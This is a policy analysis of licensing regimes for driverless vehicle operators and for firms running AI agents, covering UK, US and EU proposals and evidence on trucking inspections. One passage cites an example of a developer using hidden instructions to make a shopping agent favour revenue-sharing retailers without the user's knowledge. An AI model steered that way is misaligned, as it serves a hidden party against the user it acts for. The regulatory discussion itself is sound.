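The operator must be of good repute, have good financial standing and be capable of doing what the licence requires. The self-driving entity must pass the same three tests. These tests come from lorry and bus licensing, but the government has not yet decided how to apply them to driverless vehicles.

The Department for Transport suggested judging an operator's repute by criminal convictions, disciplinary action by other regulators and references. It also suggested asking whether the applicant had misled regulators anywhere in the world or failed to follow their directions. Misleading officials in California could therefore count against a company applying in Britain.

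This indicator is sensible, but a group could avoid it by applying through a new British subsidiary that has never dealt with a foreign regulator, so the rules should also count the parent company's record. The department also left it out of the corresponding list for self-driving entities. The lists are only examples, but the omission is odd because the company that makes the driving system is likely to hold much of the evidence after a crash.

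The financial test could be demanding, because the department suggested that a self-driving entity should be able to pay for software updates throughout the vehicle's life, as well as for penalties and compensation. Lorry licensing sets a sum per vehicle, but this test does not, and an overdraft or insurance might count towards it. An authorised vehicle must have a self-driving entity at all times, so if Hawthorn went bankrupt and nobody took its place, Willow's taxis would have to stop driving themselves, even if Willow had passed its own financial test as their operator.

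The department suggested that a self-driving entity might show its capability by submitting a safety management system, a document that assigns responsibilities to roles and sets out the skills each role needs. The Act does not require either company to have a qualified person like a haulier's transport manager. The regulations could require operators to have one, and the experience with lorries suggests that they should.

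### Prison for withholding information

The Act lets the government require each company to nominate a person responsible for the information it provides. That person has good reason to be careful, because the company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information that the rules require. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, though it has a defence if it can show that it took all reasonable precautions.

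The nominated person commits the same offence unless they can show that they took such precautions themselves. Senior managers are liable if they agreed to the offence or deliberately ignored it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed an increased risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and someone is then killed or seriously injured in an incident of that kind.

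These penalties would have given Cruise's managers a much stronger reason to check what officials had seen than California's daily penalty did. The government can also base fines on a company's turnover once it has set the maximum in regulations. However, a nominated person who fears prison may send every document to a lawyer first, which would slow the early reports a regulator most needs. A short deadline for an initial factual account would help.

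Unlike traffic commissioners, the government can also suspend an authorisation immediately, giving its reasons at the same time, if it suspects a serious problem with a vehicle and the matter is urgent. The Act leaves the procedure for suspending an operator's licence to the regulations, which should include a similar power. Otherwise, the government might have to stop every Hawthorn taxi in the country to stop one dangerous operator.

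### Driverless lorries and vans

A haulier with driverless lorries will probably need an ordinary operator's licence as well as the new one. The Department for Transport intends the new scheme to supplement lorry licensing, and asked which existing requirements to change or drop. Both schemes would cover the company's repute, finances, maintenance and loading.

Having two regulators assess the same company is wasteful, and it could be dangerous if they did not share information. A haulier might lose one licence because of its brakes and keep the other. The Act allows the government to give traffic commissioners a role in the new scheme. It seems best for the same commissioner to handle both licences, provided commissioners get technical help with the software.

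The new scheme would also cover driverless vans, which lorry licensing mostly leaves out. This makes sense because a driverless van has nobody on board to notice that something is wrong.

### What insurers and the industry want

Under a 2018 law, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured cyclist will therefore not have to work out whether Hawthorn or Willow was at fault.

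Insurers therefore need to know whether the system was driving, and the companies will hold the data. The Law Commissions recommended requiring whoever controls the data to give insurers what they need to settle a claim fairly. The Department for Transport has been discussing with insurers and manufacturers what to record and how quickly to share it. Some of the data may be commercially sensitive or personal, which is a reason to limit what insurers receive, but they should at least get the time of the collision and a record of who or what was in control.

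Companies that develop the technology have mostly supported the government's approach. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) endorsed the draft safety principles for authorising vehicles as a strong and sensible foundation. This support was to be expected, because ITS UK represents the transport technology industry, which wants a clear route to market.

An operator's licence can make a fleet safer, but it can do little for the drivers the fleet replaces. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that private hire drivers told the committee they were desperately worried about their livelihoods. The committee wants Transport for London to seek funding and a fair transition for them. The government's call for evidence cites an estimate that self-driving technology could create 38,000 jobs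 across Britain by 2035, fewer than the number of drivers Uber alone had in London in 2019.

### Permits for driverless taxis

Since 15 May 2026, one part of the Act has allowed companies to apply to DVSA for a permit to carry passengers in self-driving vehicles, or in vehicles they are testing for that purpose. The permit sets the area, the vehicles, the period and any conditions. The usual taxi, minicab and bus licensing laws do not apply to the service.

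A permit can last up to five years. The first ones will last about 12 to 18 months, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). Of the 137 people and organisations that answered a question about short initial permits, 86 were in favour. Technology companies and local authorities generally supported short permits for pilots. One minicab operator asked why permits needed to expire, since licences in other regulated industries often don't. An expiry date is useful for a technology that changes this quickly because the company has to prove itself again when its permit runs out.

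The government needs the consent of the local licensing authority before it can permit a driverless service that resembles a taxi or minicab. In London this is Transport for London (TfL), which has six weeks to reply. If it does not reply, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed. Six weeks is very little time to judge an unfamiliar company, given that TfL allowed itself four extra months to investigate Uber in 2017.

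The London Assembly Transport Committee wants the government to transfer the permit power to TfL. It also heard about poor interactions between driverless vehicles and emergency services, and found no convincing plan for protecting a passenger during an assault or medical emergency. A no-user-in-charge operator would have to handle these problems, so the companies seem underprepared for that job.

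London's first self-driving taxi service did not use the new permits. Uber and Wayve, a British developer, began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026, with a licensed minicab driver in every car. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that Transport for London had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial. The driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout the journey. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported that no company had completed the first stage of the permit process in London when the service launched.

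### What still needs regulations

Nobody can hold a no-user-in-charge operator's licence yet. The Act obliges the government to require a self-driving entity for every authorised vehicle, but lets it choose whether to create operator licences. The government plans to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, more than three years after Parliament passed it.

The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved its statement of safety principles. It published a draft in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles*. The draft had ten principles and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's article *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

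The operator rules are further behind. The December 2025 call for evidence on what a licence should require was the fourth on putting the Act into practice since that summer (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026, *Regulating the future*). Officials planned to consult again, on the drafted rules, in the second half of 2026 (TransportXtra, *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched*).

The government explained in its *Automated passenger services (APS) permitting scheme consultation* (2025) that passenger permits will continue after the new rules take effect. A driverless taxi service could then need four permissions: technical approval of the vehicle, authorisation for it to drive itself, an operator's licence and a passenger permit. That may be too much paperwork for a small company, especially if each regulator asks for the same evidence.

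The government hopes to learn from the early passenger services before it finishes the rules. Cars like Uber's and Wayve's can teach it something about the driving but very little about the operator's work, because the person in the driver's seat can help the passenger when the car breaks down.

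## Authorisation, registers and duties for firms using AI agents

Britain has not yet written the rules for companies that run driverless vehicles, but companies already deploy AI agents that spend their customers' money. Britain requires these companies to have permission for certain financial activities. American proposals would require agents to be registered or to work within recorded limits. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on some deployers but does not require them to hold a licence.

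| Approach | Who it covers | What someone checks beforehand | What the authorities can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation (Britain) | Companies carrying on regulated financial activities | The company's money, managers and controls | Permission for some or all of those activities |
| Registration (proposed) | Individual agents | Mainly who is responsible for the agent | The agent's registration |
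| Duties (EU) | Companies using AI systems that the law classes as high-risk | The system, but not the company using it | The system, since the deployer holds no licence |

Hazel, an invented company, uses an AI agent to pay household bills for its 50,000 customers. It buys the agent from a software firm and sets the agent's limits. The agent finds gas and phone bills in customers' email and pays them from the customers' bank accounts. One morning a fraudster sends 3,000 customers a fake £140 gas bill with new bank details for the supplier. The agent pays all 3,000 bills, and by evening the customers have lost £420,000.

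### Permission to handle money

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. The document is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as banks. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) says the regulator's main concern is agents that do more than give information. A company whose agent starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions must work out which of these activities need authorisation.

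A company cannot avoid this by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which activities need permission. Davies, in *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary*, puts the principle briefly: the FCA regulates activities, not technologies. Hazel's position therefore depends on what its agent does:

- If the agent only finds bills in the customer's email and sends reminders, Hazel may need no authorisation.
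- If it also reads the customer's bank account, Hazel may need permission to provide an information service.
- If it pays the bills, Hazel is probably providing a payment service.
- If it finds a loan when the account is short of money, Hazel may be acting as a credit broker.
- If it recommends an investment for whatever is left, Hazel may be giving financial advice.

Hazel could move from the top of this list to the bottom through software updates, without hiring anyone or opening an office. Stan reports that the FCA has warned that some products will need authorisation at launch and others will come to need it as they change. The FCA plans to keep assessing services as they develop, but it may not know that Hazel has switched on a new feature unless Hazel tells it or a customer complains.

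### What the FCA checks

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 sets the conditions for most authorised firms. A company must have enough money, staff and systems, be fit and proper, and have a suitable business model. The FCA must also be able to supervise it effectively. The company must meet these conditions for as long as it is authorised, just as Rowan Haulage must keep meeting the conditions of its operator licence.

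Nobody asks Rowan whether its business model is sound, but the question would be useful for Hazel, which might charge customers nothing and earn its income through commission from energy suppliers. The condition about supervision may matter even more. If Hazel kept no record of why its agent accepted the new bank details, the FCA would have good grounds to doubt that it could supervise Hazel.

Companies that only provide payment services normally get permission under separate rules, the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which apply similar tests to their money, managers and controls. A company that starts payments from accounts held at other firms must also have professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee.

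The FCA can cancel a permission, remove an activity from it or attach new requirements, and in urgent cases it can act immediately. On the day of the fraud, it could therefore bar Hazel's agent from paying unfamiliar bank accounts and let Hazel challenge the order afterwards. Traffic commissioners have no comparable power over a haulier's whole licence.

A bank that replaces its payment clerks with AI agents does not need new permission, because it is still doing something it is already authorised to do. The FCA may have authorised the bank decades before AI agents were in use. It can ask the bank questions at any time, but the change does not automatically give it a reason to. Lorry licensing partly avoids this weakness, since Rowan needs permission to add an eleventh lorry.

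### The executive in charge

An authorised firm remains responsible for complying with the rules whether it built or bought its AI system. The FCA has reminded firms that this responsibility extends to their senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the FCA generally has to approve people before they take the top jobs at a bank, an insurer or most other authorised firms. Each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can fine or ban the manager responsible for the area where the breach happened for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

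This is a stronger arrangement than a haulier's part-time transport manager, because the executive who runs a bank's payments can usually order the engineers to switch an agent off. But reasonable steps are harder to define for an agent than for a lorry. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in real time and under stress. It has also outlined good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). An executive who had never asked whether the agent could pay a new bank account would struggle to show that they had taken reasonable steps.

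The regime has not traditionally covered companies authorised only to provide payment services. If Hazel is one of these, its chief executive may have less at stake personally than a bank executive whose agent does the same work, which is hard to justify to a customer who has lost £140.

Hazel would still have to follow the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives. Fraudsters sent fake invoices long before AI agents existed, so Hazel would struggle to argue that this harm was unforeseeable.

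### The Mills Review and the letter to ministers

The FCA's statement followed its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, launched in January 2026 and led by one of its executives, Sheldon Mills. The review was to consider consumers, competition and growth, with wholesale markets and jobs largely outside its scope. The FCA published the result in July. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), its key message was that AI is moving from the back office into the delivery of regulated services, which calls for careful analysis of authorisation, outsourcing and accountability.

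The FCA also expects agents to gain influence over what people buy. It forecasts that by 2030 agents may be able to switch a customer's insurer, or carry out other transactions, with delegated authority, according to Insurance News' *AI agents to be ‘powerful gatekeepers’*. Whoever controls the agent would then influence which products the customer sees. An agent like Hazel's could move people to a cheaper energy supplier, or to a more expensive one because it pays Hazel the most.

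The FCA says it does not plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on existing frameworks. In a speech titled *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, insisted that accountability for regulated activities must remain clear. Rathi has named automated bill management as one possible use of agents, according to Charltons Quantum. He also recognised that traditional rule-making will not be enough to keep pace, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

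Banks like this approach. Their trade association, UK Finance (2025), argued that regulators should not add rules prematurely and should focus on points of real uncertainty. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that British banks led their European rivals in testing agents with customers, partly because the FCA gives firms a place to experiment. This is evidence that the approach encourages banks to try agents, but it gives little indication of whether customers are safer.

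Agents also cause problems that no single regulator covers. The FCA works with the competition, data protection and communications regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers. The DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on their joint work and on what they expect from companies bringing personal agents to market.

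Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the letter's complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Licensing reduces this problem because an applicant has to talk to the regulator before starting work. The FCA can require this for payments and loans, but for many other things a personal agent might do, regulators depend on companies choosing to contact them.

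Loosemore criticises the government for publishing no position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. This gap would soon affect Hazel, since council tax is a household bill too. A council that received thousands of payments and queries from agents would have no national policy on which agents to deal with.

### The customer's permission

Banks have a similar problem with agents they do not run. The FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

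Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate in 2026. The bill would require consumer-facing agents to keep records of what they did and to work under a documented permission from the user, with a defined scope, that the user could revoke. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* adds that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would identify technical standards for matters such as proving an agent's identity to an online platform.

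If customers had allowed the agent to pay only bank accounts they had already approved, it would have rejected the fake bill, which could have prevented Hazel's loss. A spending limit of £200 would not have stopped the payments, because each was only £140. Many customers would choose the spending limit because it is the more obvious precaution, so Hazel should probably set the approved-accounts restriction for them.

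Revocation by the user is also slow when a fault affects everyone, because each of Hazel's customers would have to notice it and withdraw permission separately. The records would be more useful. An investigator could use them to see which bills the agent had paid and what it was allowed to pay, but they would not show everything the customer needs to know. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a developer that uses instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share their revenue. A customer can consent to the agent's purchases without knowing about that arrangement.

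### Finding the company behind an agent

Software can already show a bank that an agent has permission to use an account. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the technical protocols for this do not establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly authorised it.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a public register of AI agents, modelled on company registration. An American company must register the name and address of someone who can receive legal papers, so anyone suing it does not have to find its shareholders. Hadfield argues that agents acting with a high degree of autonomy in markets need similar identification that is public, lasting and traceable. If the law held the user or developer liable for an agent, the register would link the agent to that person or company.

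Registrars would at first check little beyond who is responsible for each agent. Governments could later add standards for how developers train agents and how agents behave. Businesses dealing with an agent would have a legal duty to verify its registration, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work. A registrar could then effectively shut down an agent by revoking its registration. If Hazel's agent lost its registration, banks would have to refuse its payments, whether or not Hazel cooperated.

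That could stop a fraud within minutes, much faster than a public inquiry could. The register would do less to identify the company responsible in Hazel's case, because Hazel's customers already know whose service they signed up for. Courts have not found it hard to identify the responsible company either. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Registration is more useful to those who never chose the agent, such as a gas company that receives 10,000 false complaints from software it cannot trace.

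Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from a workshop held that August with 25 people from universities, AI laboratories, industry and regulatory bodies. An agent would get an identifier that works like a number plate. A bank could see that the agent was registered but not who had registered it. The registry could trace the person responsible when necessary. A separate profile would list the models the agent uses, the tests those models have been through, who the agent acts for and what it may do.

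Under this design, each business would decide how much to check. It could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists or ask for parts of the profile. The scheme would be much easier to start because it would need no new law or public body and could begin with standards that industry already has or is developing. But leaving the checks to businesses weakens the off-switch, because revoking a registration stops an agent only where businesses look it up. A bank might check a £5,000 transfer but not a £140 gas bill, and Hazel's customers lost their money in payments of £140. Hadfield's earlier paper warns that private schemes can manage relations only among their own members and the parties to a transaction, so protecting anyone else requires public registration.

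Copying creates another difficulty, because Hazel might start a new copy of its agent for each bill and shut it down seconds later. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that can follow agents as companies copy, split and merge them, whether the agents exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. But if the registrar can act only against a single copy, Hazel can launch another with the same fault. The registrar would need the power to block all of Hazel's agents, and would then be deciding whether the company should run agents at all, which is a licensing decision. It would also have to watch for Hazel returning under another name, as some American trucking companies do.

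Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* discusses a similar proposal for agents with nobody behind them. Companies that sell such an agent computing power or move its money would be liable for dealing with one that was unregistered or had no capital. The essay's title recalls a US government campaign of the 2010s that pressured banks over their dealings with some lawful but unpopular businesses. The comparison is partly fair, because a bank that risks a penalty for accepting the wrong agent and earns almost nothing from accepting the right one may refuse them all. A quick and reliable official check would reduce that risk, provided a bank that used it was safe from liability.

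### A bond at the highest tier

Being able to find a company does not mean that it can pay. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register with three tiers:

| Tier | What it requires or provides |
|---|---|
| Basic | A unique identifier that makes the agent visible to the legal system |
| Standard | A defined legal status, with protections that encourage companies to join |
| Full | A surety bond, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read |

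A surety bond is a promise by a third party, often an insurer, to pay if the company does not. Unlike the money Rowan Haulage keeps for repairs, Werbach's bond would be available to people with a claim. But a £100,000 bond would cover less than a quarter of the £420,000 that Hazel's customers lost. The bond would have to grow with the amount the agent can move in a day, or Hazel would have to reduce that amount to fit the bond.

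The bond might be more useful for preventing the fraud than for covering the loss afterwards. An insurer that could lose £420,000 has a reason to ask whether the agent can pay unfamiliar accounts, and to charge more if it can. Werbach expects the register to supply the information that an insurance market for agents needs. Until insurers have several years of claims to study, though, they will be guessing at prices and may refuse to cover small companies.

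The protections offered include limited liability, which caps what a company can lose. This would give companies a good reason to register, but customers could recover less than they can now if the cap is low and the bond is small. As a safeguard, Werbach would let courts set the protection aside, as they occasionally do when an owner abuses a company's separate legal status. Victims would then have to sue for compensation that the bond was supposed to provide without a lawsuit.

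Werbach's scheme does not depend on government mandates. This is its main weakness as a substitute for a licence, because a careless company with little money has the least reason to pay for the highest tier. A bank could insist on a bond before accepting an agent's payments, but only if its competitors did the same or the law required it.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union has chosen to tell deployers how to behave without first deciding whether to let them start. Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to deployers of high-risk AI systems. They must:

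- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure the data they put in is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control it;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a serious risk;
- keep the logs they control for at least six months;
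- tell people when the system makes or helps to make certain decisions about them.

Many of these duties would suit an operator licence, but no regulator interviews the deployer beforehand or asks whether it can afford to meet them. The system's provider is responsible for the checks before launch, which mostly concern the system itself.

The duties would probably not apply to Hazel's bill payments. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain European safety laws, or if it is meant for use in one of eight listed areas. The list does not include paying a gas bill, but it does include assessing creditworthiness, so Hazel would come under Article 26 if its agent started to decide which customers could have a loan. Even if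 Article 26 did not apply, European payments law would generally require Hazel to get authorisation before it moved customers' money, as British law does.

The duties also start later than planned. The EU has moved the date for deployers of systems in the listed areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. A company that starts using a high-risk agent today therefore has about a year before it must follow the first of these rules.

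### Do the duties fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on assumptions that don't hold for agents. It treats an AI system as having clear boundaries when a company begins to use it, fairly stable risks, and separate roles for the businesses involved. But an agent can use new tools, plan long sequences of actions and adapt as it goes. The provider's instructions, which the company has a duty to follow, may therefore not cover what the agent does. Anthropic's vending-machine agent once offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and no instruction manual would have told the office how to respond.

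They also find that agents widen the gaps in what each company knows. The model's developer may know about a weakness that the software firm has not heard of, and Hazel may be the first to see the losses. Article 26 requires Hazel to report serious risks to the provider, but deployers also need information from providers, including prompt warning when the model behind their agent changes.

They consider the Act's approach to human oversight ill-suited to systems that companies intend to run largely without people, but this criticism is only partly convincing. If each of Hazel's customers has eight bills a month, the agent makes 400,000 payments a month. Spending 30 seconds on each would take more than 3,300 hours, or the full-time work of about 22 people, and Hazel would have little reason to use an agent. But a competent supervisor could instead require the customer's approval for any new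 bank account, check a sample of payments, and stop the agent when 3,000 customers suddenly owe the same amount to the same unfamiliar payee. The duty can work for agents if regulators judge companies on the limits they set and how quickly they react, rather than expecting a person to approve each action.

Enforcement is a more serious problem. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate the division of work between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. The authorities can also restrict a dangerous system or take it off the market, which works well if the software is at fault. If a deployer is careless with a sound product, they can fine it and order it to correct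 its conduct, but they can't restrict its licence because it doesn't have one.

Most of these requirements would not apply to Birch, the marketplace with no limit on refunds. Settling complaints about parcels is not one of the Act's listed uses, and Birch would probably not need the FCA's authorisation to decide who gets a refund. A register would help the sellers prove whose agent had taken their money, but they already knew whose it was.

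## Whether operator licensing makes fleets safer

A regulator that can withdraw a licence has more power over a careless company than the European authorities have over a deployer that breaches Article 26, but that does not mean licensed fleets have fewer crashes. Britain has had traffic commissioners for about 95 years, yet there are few good measurements of how licensing affects safety.

### Four effects in one licence

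An operator licence could make British lorries safer in four ways:

- screening, if commissioners refuse companies that would have run dangerous lorries;
- inspection, if an examiner finds worn brakes at Rowan Haulage and the company repairs them;
- threat, if Rowan replaces its tyres early because it is afraid of losing its licence;
- removal, if a commissioner closes a company before its lorries hurt somebody.

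A government can have some of these without the others. Examiners can inspect a business that has no licence, and for years the American trucking regulator, FMCSA, gave most newcomers permission to operate with hardly any screening.

The effect of the licence itself is hard to measure because there are no unlicensed ten-lorry hauliers to compare with Rowan. Inspectors also tend to visit companies they already suspect, so inspected companies can look worse than others even if the inspections help. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons between inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate. The National Academies' *Analysis of Carrier-Level Safety Data* (2024) looked for traits that safer trucking companies share, but its design could not show that those traits made them safer.

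### Inspections by lottery

Researchers can avoid much of this problem if the regulator picks some inspections at random. California's workplace safety agency did so in industries with many injuries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers found no loss of sales or jobs.

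The U.S. Department of Labor reviewed this evidence and rated it moderate. The researchers did not have the inspecting agency's original list of eligible workplaces, so they matched each inspected firm with another in the same industry and region. The two groups could have differed in unrecorded ways, though their injury trends before the inspections were similar.

The same researchers then studied a proper lottery run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, covers 13,251 hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010, about 14% of them in transport and warehousing. Workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over the next few years. OSHA inspected only about 80% of them, and for those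 the reduction was 4%. If inspections had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about seven times in 100, just above the usual cutoff of five.

The 4% figure is probably too low, because OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces it had not selected. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The estimate in the earlier analysis was 0.8 over four years. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so it spent roughly $1,400 to $4,250 per serious injury prevented. That seems cheap, although employers also had costs.

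Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect. This supports the idea behind DVSA's risk scores, although it does not show that DVSA's formula picks the right hauliers.

A factory is easier to inspect than a fleet that is on the road all day, so the benefit may not be as large for lorries. But OSHA does not license these workplaces, which suggests that inspections can reduce injuries even when the company has no licence to lose.

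### How much is luck?

FMCSA claims much larger benefits for its work with trucking and bus companies. Burrill (2024) estimates in *FMCSA Safety Program Effectiveness Measurement* that the agency's warning letters and investigations in the 2021 financial year prevented 11,305 crashes and saved 370 lives. Warning letters account for about three-quarters of the estimated benefit.

Burrill compared each company's crashes per vehicle in the 12 months before and after FMCSA contacted it. He then subtracted the change among more than 1.1 million companies that FMCSA had not contacted. On this measure, crash rates fell by 64% at companies with one to five vehicles and by 4% at those with more than 100.

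FMCSA often contacts companies just after a bad year, which can make its contact look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 one-truck companies are equally safe, and each has a one-in-20 chance of a crash every year. About 50 will crash this year, and the regulator sends each of them a letter. Next year only two or three of those 50 will crash again, even if they all ignore the letter. The regulator could then report that its letters had cut these companies' crashes by 95%.

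Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Burrill acknowledges that the model cannot measure it. The comparison group doesn't help, because nobody picked those companies for having had a bad year. Burrill's figures for the smallest companies, from which the rates for the second year follow, suggest that the problem is severe:

| Companies with 1-5 vehicles | Number | Crashes per 100 vehicles, year before | Crashes per 100 vehicles, year after |
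|---|---|---|---|
| Crash record bad enough to trigger action | 1,781 | 51.0 | 6.9 |
| Contacted for other reasons | 9,589 | 5.8 | 6.0 |

The two groups' crash rates started far apart and ended almost equal. A single crash gives a company with two trucks a rate of 50 per 100, so much of the fall in the top row probably comes from companies that had been unlucky returning to their usual rates. Among larger companies that FMCSA contacted for other reasons, crash rates rose by 14% to 17% relative to the comparison group. Letters and investigations are unlikely to have made these companies more dangerous, but some of them may have had a lucky year beforehand.

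FMCSA's *Carrier Intervention Effectiveness Model* shows the estimated number of crashes prevented rising from 8,379 in 2019 to 11,305 in 2021, even though the agency cut its comprehensive on-site investigations from 5,494 to 2,064. FMCSA could test whether its warning letters work by sending them to a random half of the companies that qualify and making the rest wait a year.

*Impact of federal compliance reviews of trucking companies* (Chen, 2008) compared 9,592 trucking firms that had a full federal review between 1996 and 2003 with 109,736 that never had one. In the years before their review, crashes at the reviewed firms rose by an average of 19% a year. They fell by 27% in the year of the review and by about 4% a year afterward.

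Chen argues that luck alone could not explain several straight years of rising crashes. This is a fair point, but he did not know how many trucks the firms had before 2003, and a growing firm will have more crashes because it has more trucks. He also notes that crashes fell about as much at firms with satisfactory ratings as at firms with poor ones. That may be evidence against the reviews, since a review should help most where the inspector finds the most problems.

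### Threat and removal

Some companies respond when they are about to lose their permission to operate. GAO found that 1,196 carriers faced an unsatisfactory rating after reviews in fiscal year 2005. Of these, 881 made safety improvements and FMCSA put 309 out of service. GAO counted changes, not crashes, but companies might have responded much more slowly to a regulator without the power to stop them from operating.

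Moses and Savage (1992) provide some evidence on crashes in *The Effectiveness of Motor Carrier Safety Audits*. They studied 13,053 trucking firms that federal inspectors had audited between 1986 and 1989, and found that firms rated unsatisfactory improved substantially once inspectors returned. Luck may explain less of this improvement than of Burrill's results, because the ratings seem to have depended little on a firm's recent accidents. In later work, summarised in Savage's *Empirical Research on Truck Safety*, they estimated that firms the government singled out for action after an audit cut their crash rates by 43%. The benefits were more than four times the costs.

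Moses and Savage nevertheless found no detectable improvement across the industry. Firms with an unsatisfactory rating drove only 6% of the miles in their sample, so even if they had all cut their crashes by 43%, total crashes would have fallen by only about 3%. A change that small is easy to miss in poor accident data.

Licensing could do much more if it also influenced companies that inspectors never visit. Savage assumed that this deterrent effect was worth 25% of the direct benefits, with a credible maximum of 50%. FMCSA's *Compliance Review Effectiveness Model* (2012) leaves deterrence out.

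An American carrier that has stayed out of trouble has little reason to worry about an investigation. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*, a trade association's 2026 plan for reforming the agency, counts 7,145 investigations in 2025 among about 700,000 carriers, or one for every 98. Only 1,356 of them examined the carrier's overall compliance, or one for every 516 carriers. A British lorry operator is about as likely to face a public inquiry as an American carrier is to face any investigation, so the threat should be stronger in Britain, but nobody has measured it.

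Estimates of the safety benefits of closing companies also rest on assumptions. When FMCSA closes a company, Burrill assumes that its crash rate would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as at similar companies that stayed open. This is a cautious way to estimate the benefit if the trucks leave the road, but it overstates the benefit if the owner registers them under a new name. Crashes at other companies that take over the freight may also offset some of the benefit. Chen's study covers only firms that were still active in 2004, so it can't be used to test these estimates.

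### When regulators get what they measure

A company may comply with a rule without becoming safer. Since December 2017, nearly all large American trucks have had to carry an electronic device that logs the driver's hours. The government had predicted that this would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that the researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found a different result.

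Researchers studied the effects of requiring electronic logging devices in trucks, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared small companies, which were the most likely to have waited for the deadline to install the devices, with eight very large companies that had installed them years earlier. Violations of the hours rules fell by 43% among companies with a single truck, but violations for speeding and other unsafe driving rose by 26%. Crashes among small companies did not fall. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that they rose by 11.6% for independent owner-operators and by 9% for companies with two to 20 trucks.

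The likely explanation is that drivers who earn more by covering more miles drove faster once they could no longer exceed the limit on their hours. The study cannot prove this. Eight giant companies are a poor comparison for thousands of one-truck businesses, because a change in the freight market might affect the two groups differently. The data also end nine months after the rule took effect. But the study is convincing enough that a regulator should not treat better compliance with one rule as proof of fewer crashes.

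Roadside inspections may have a similar weakness. When FMCSA estimates their benefits, it assumes that correcting violations helps reduce crashes. Savage reports that the benefits exceeded the costs only under the most favourable assumptions, mainly because the inspections delayed so many trucks.

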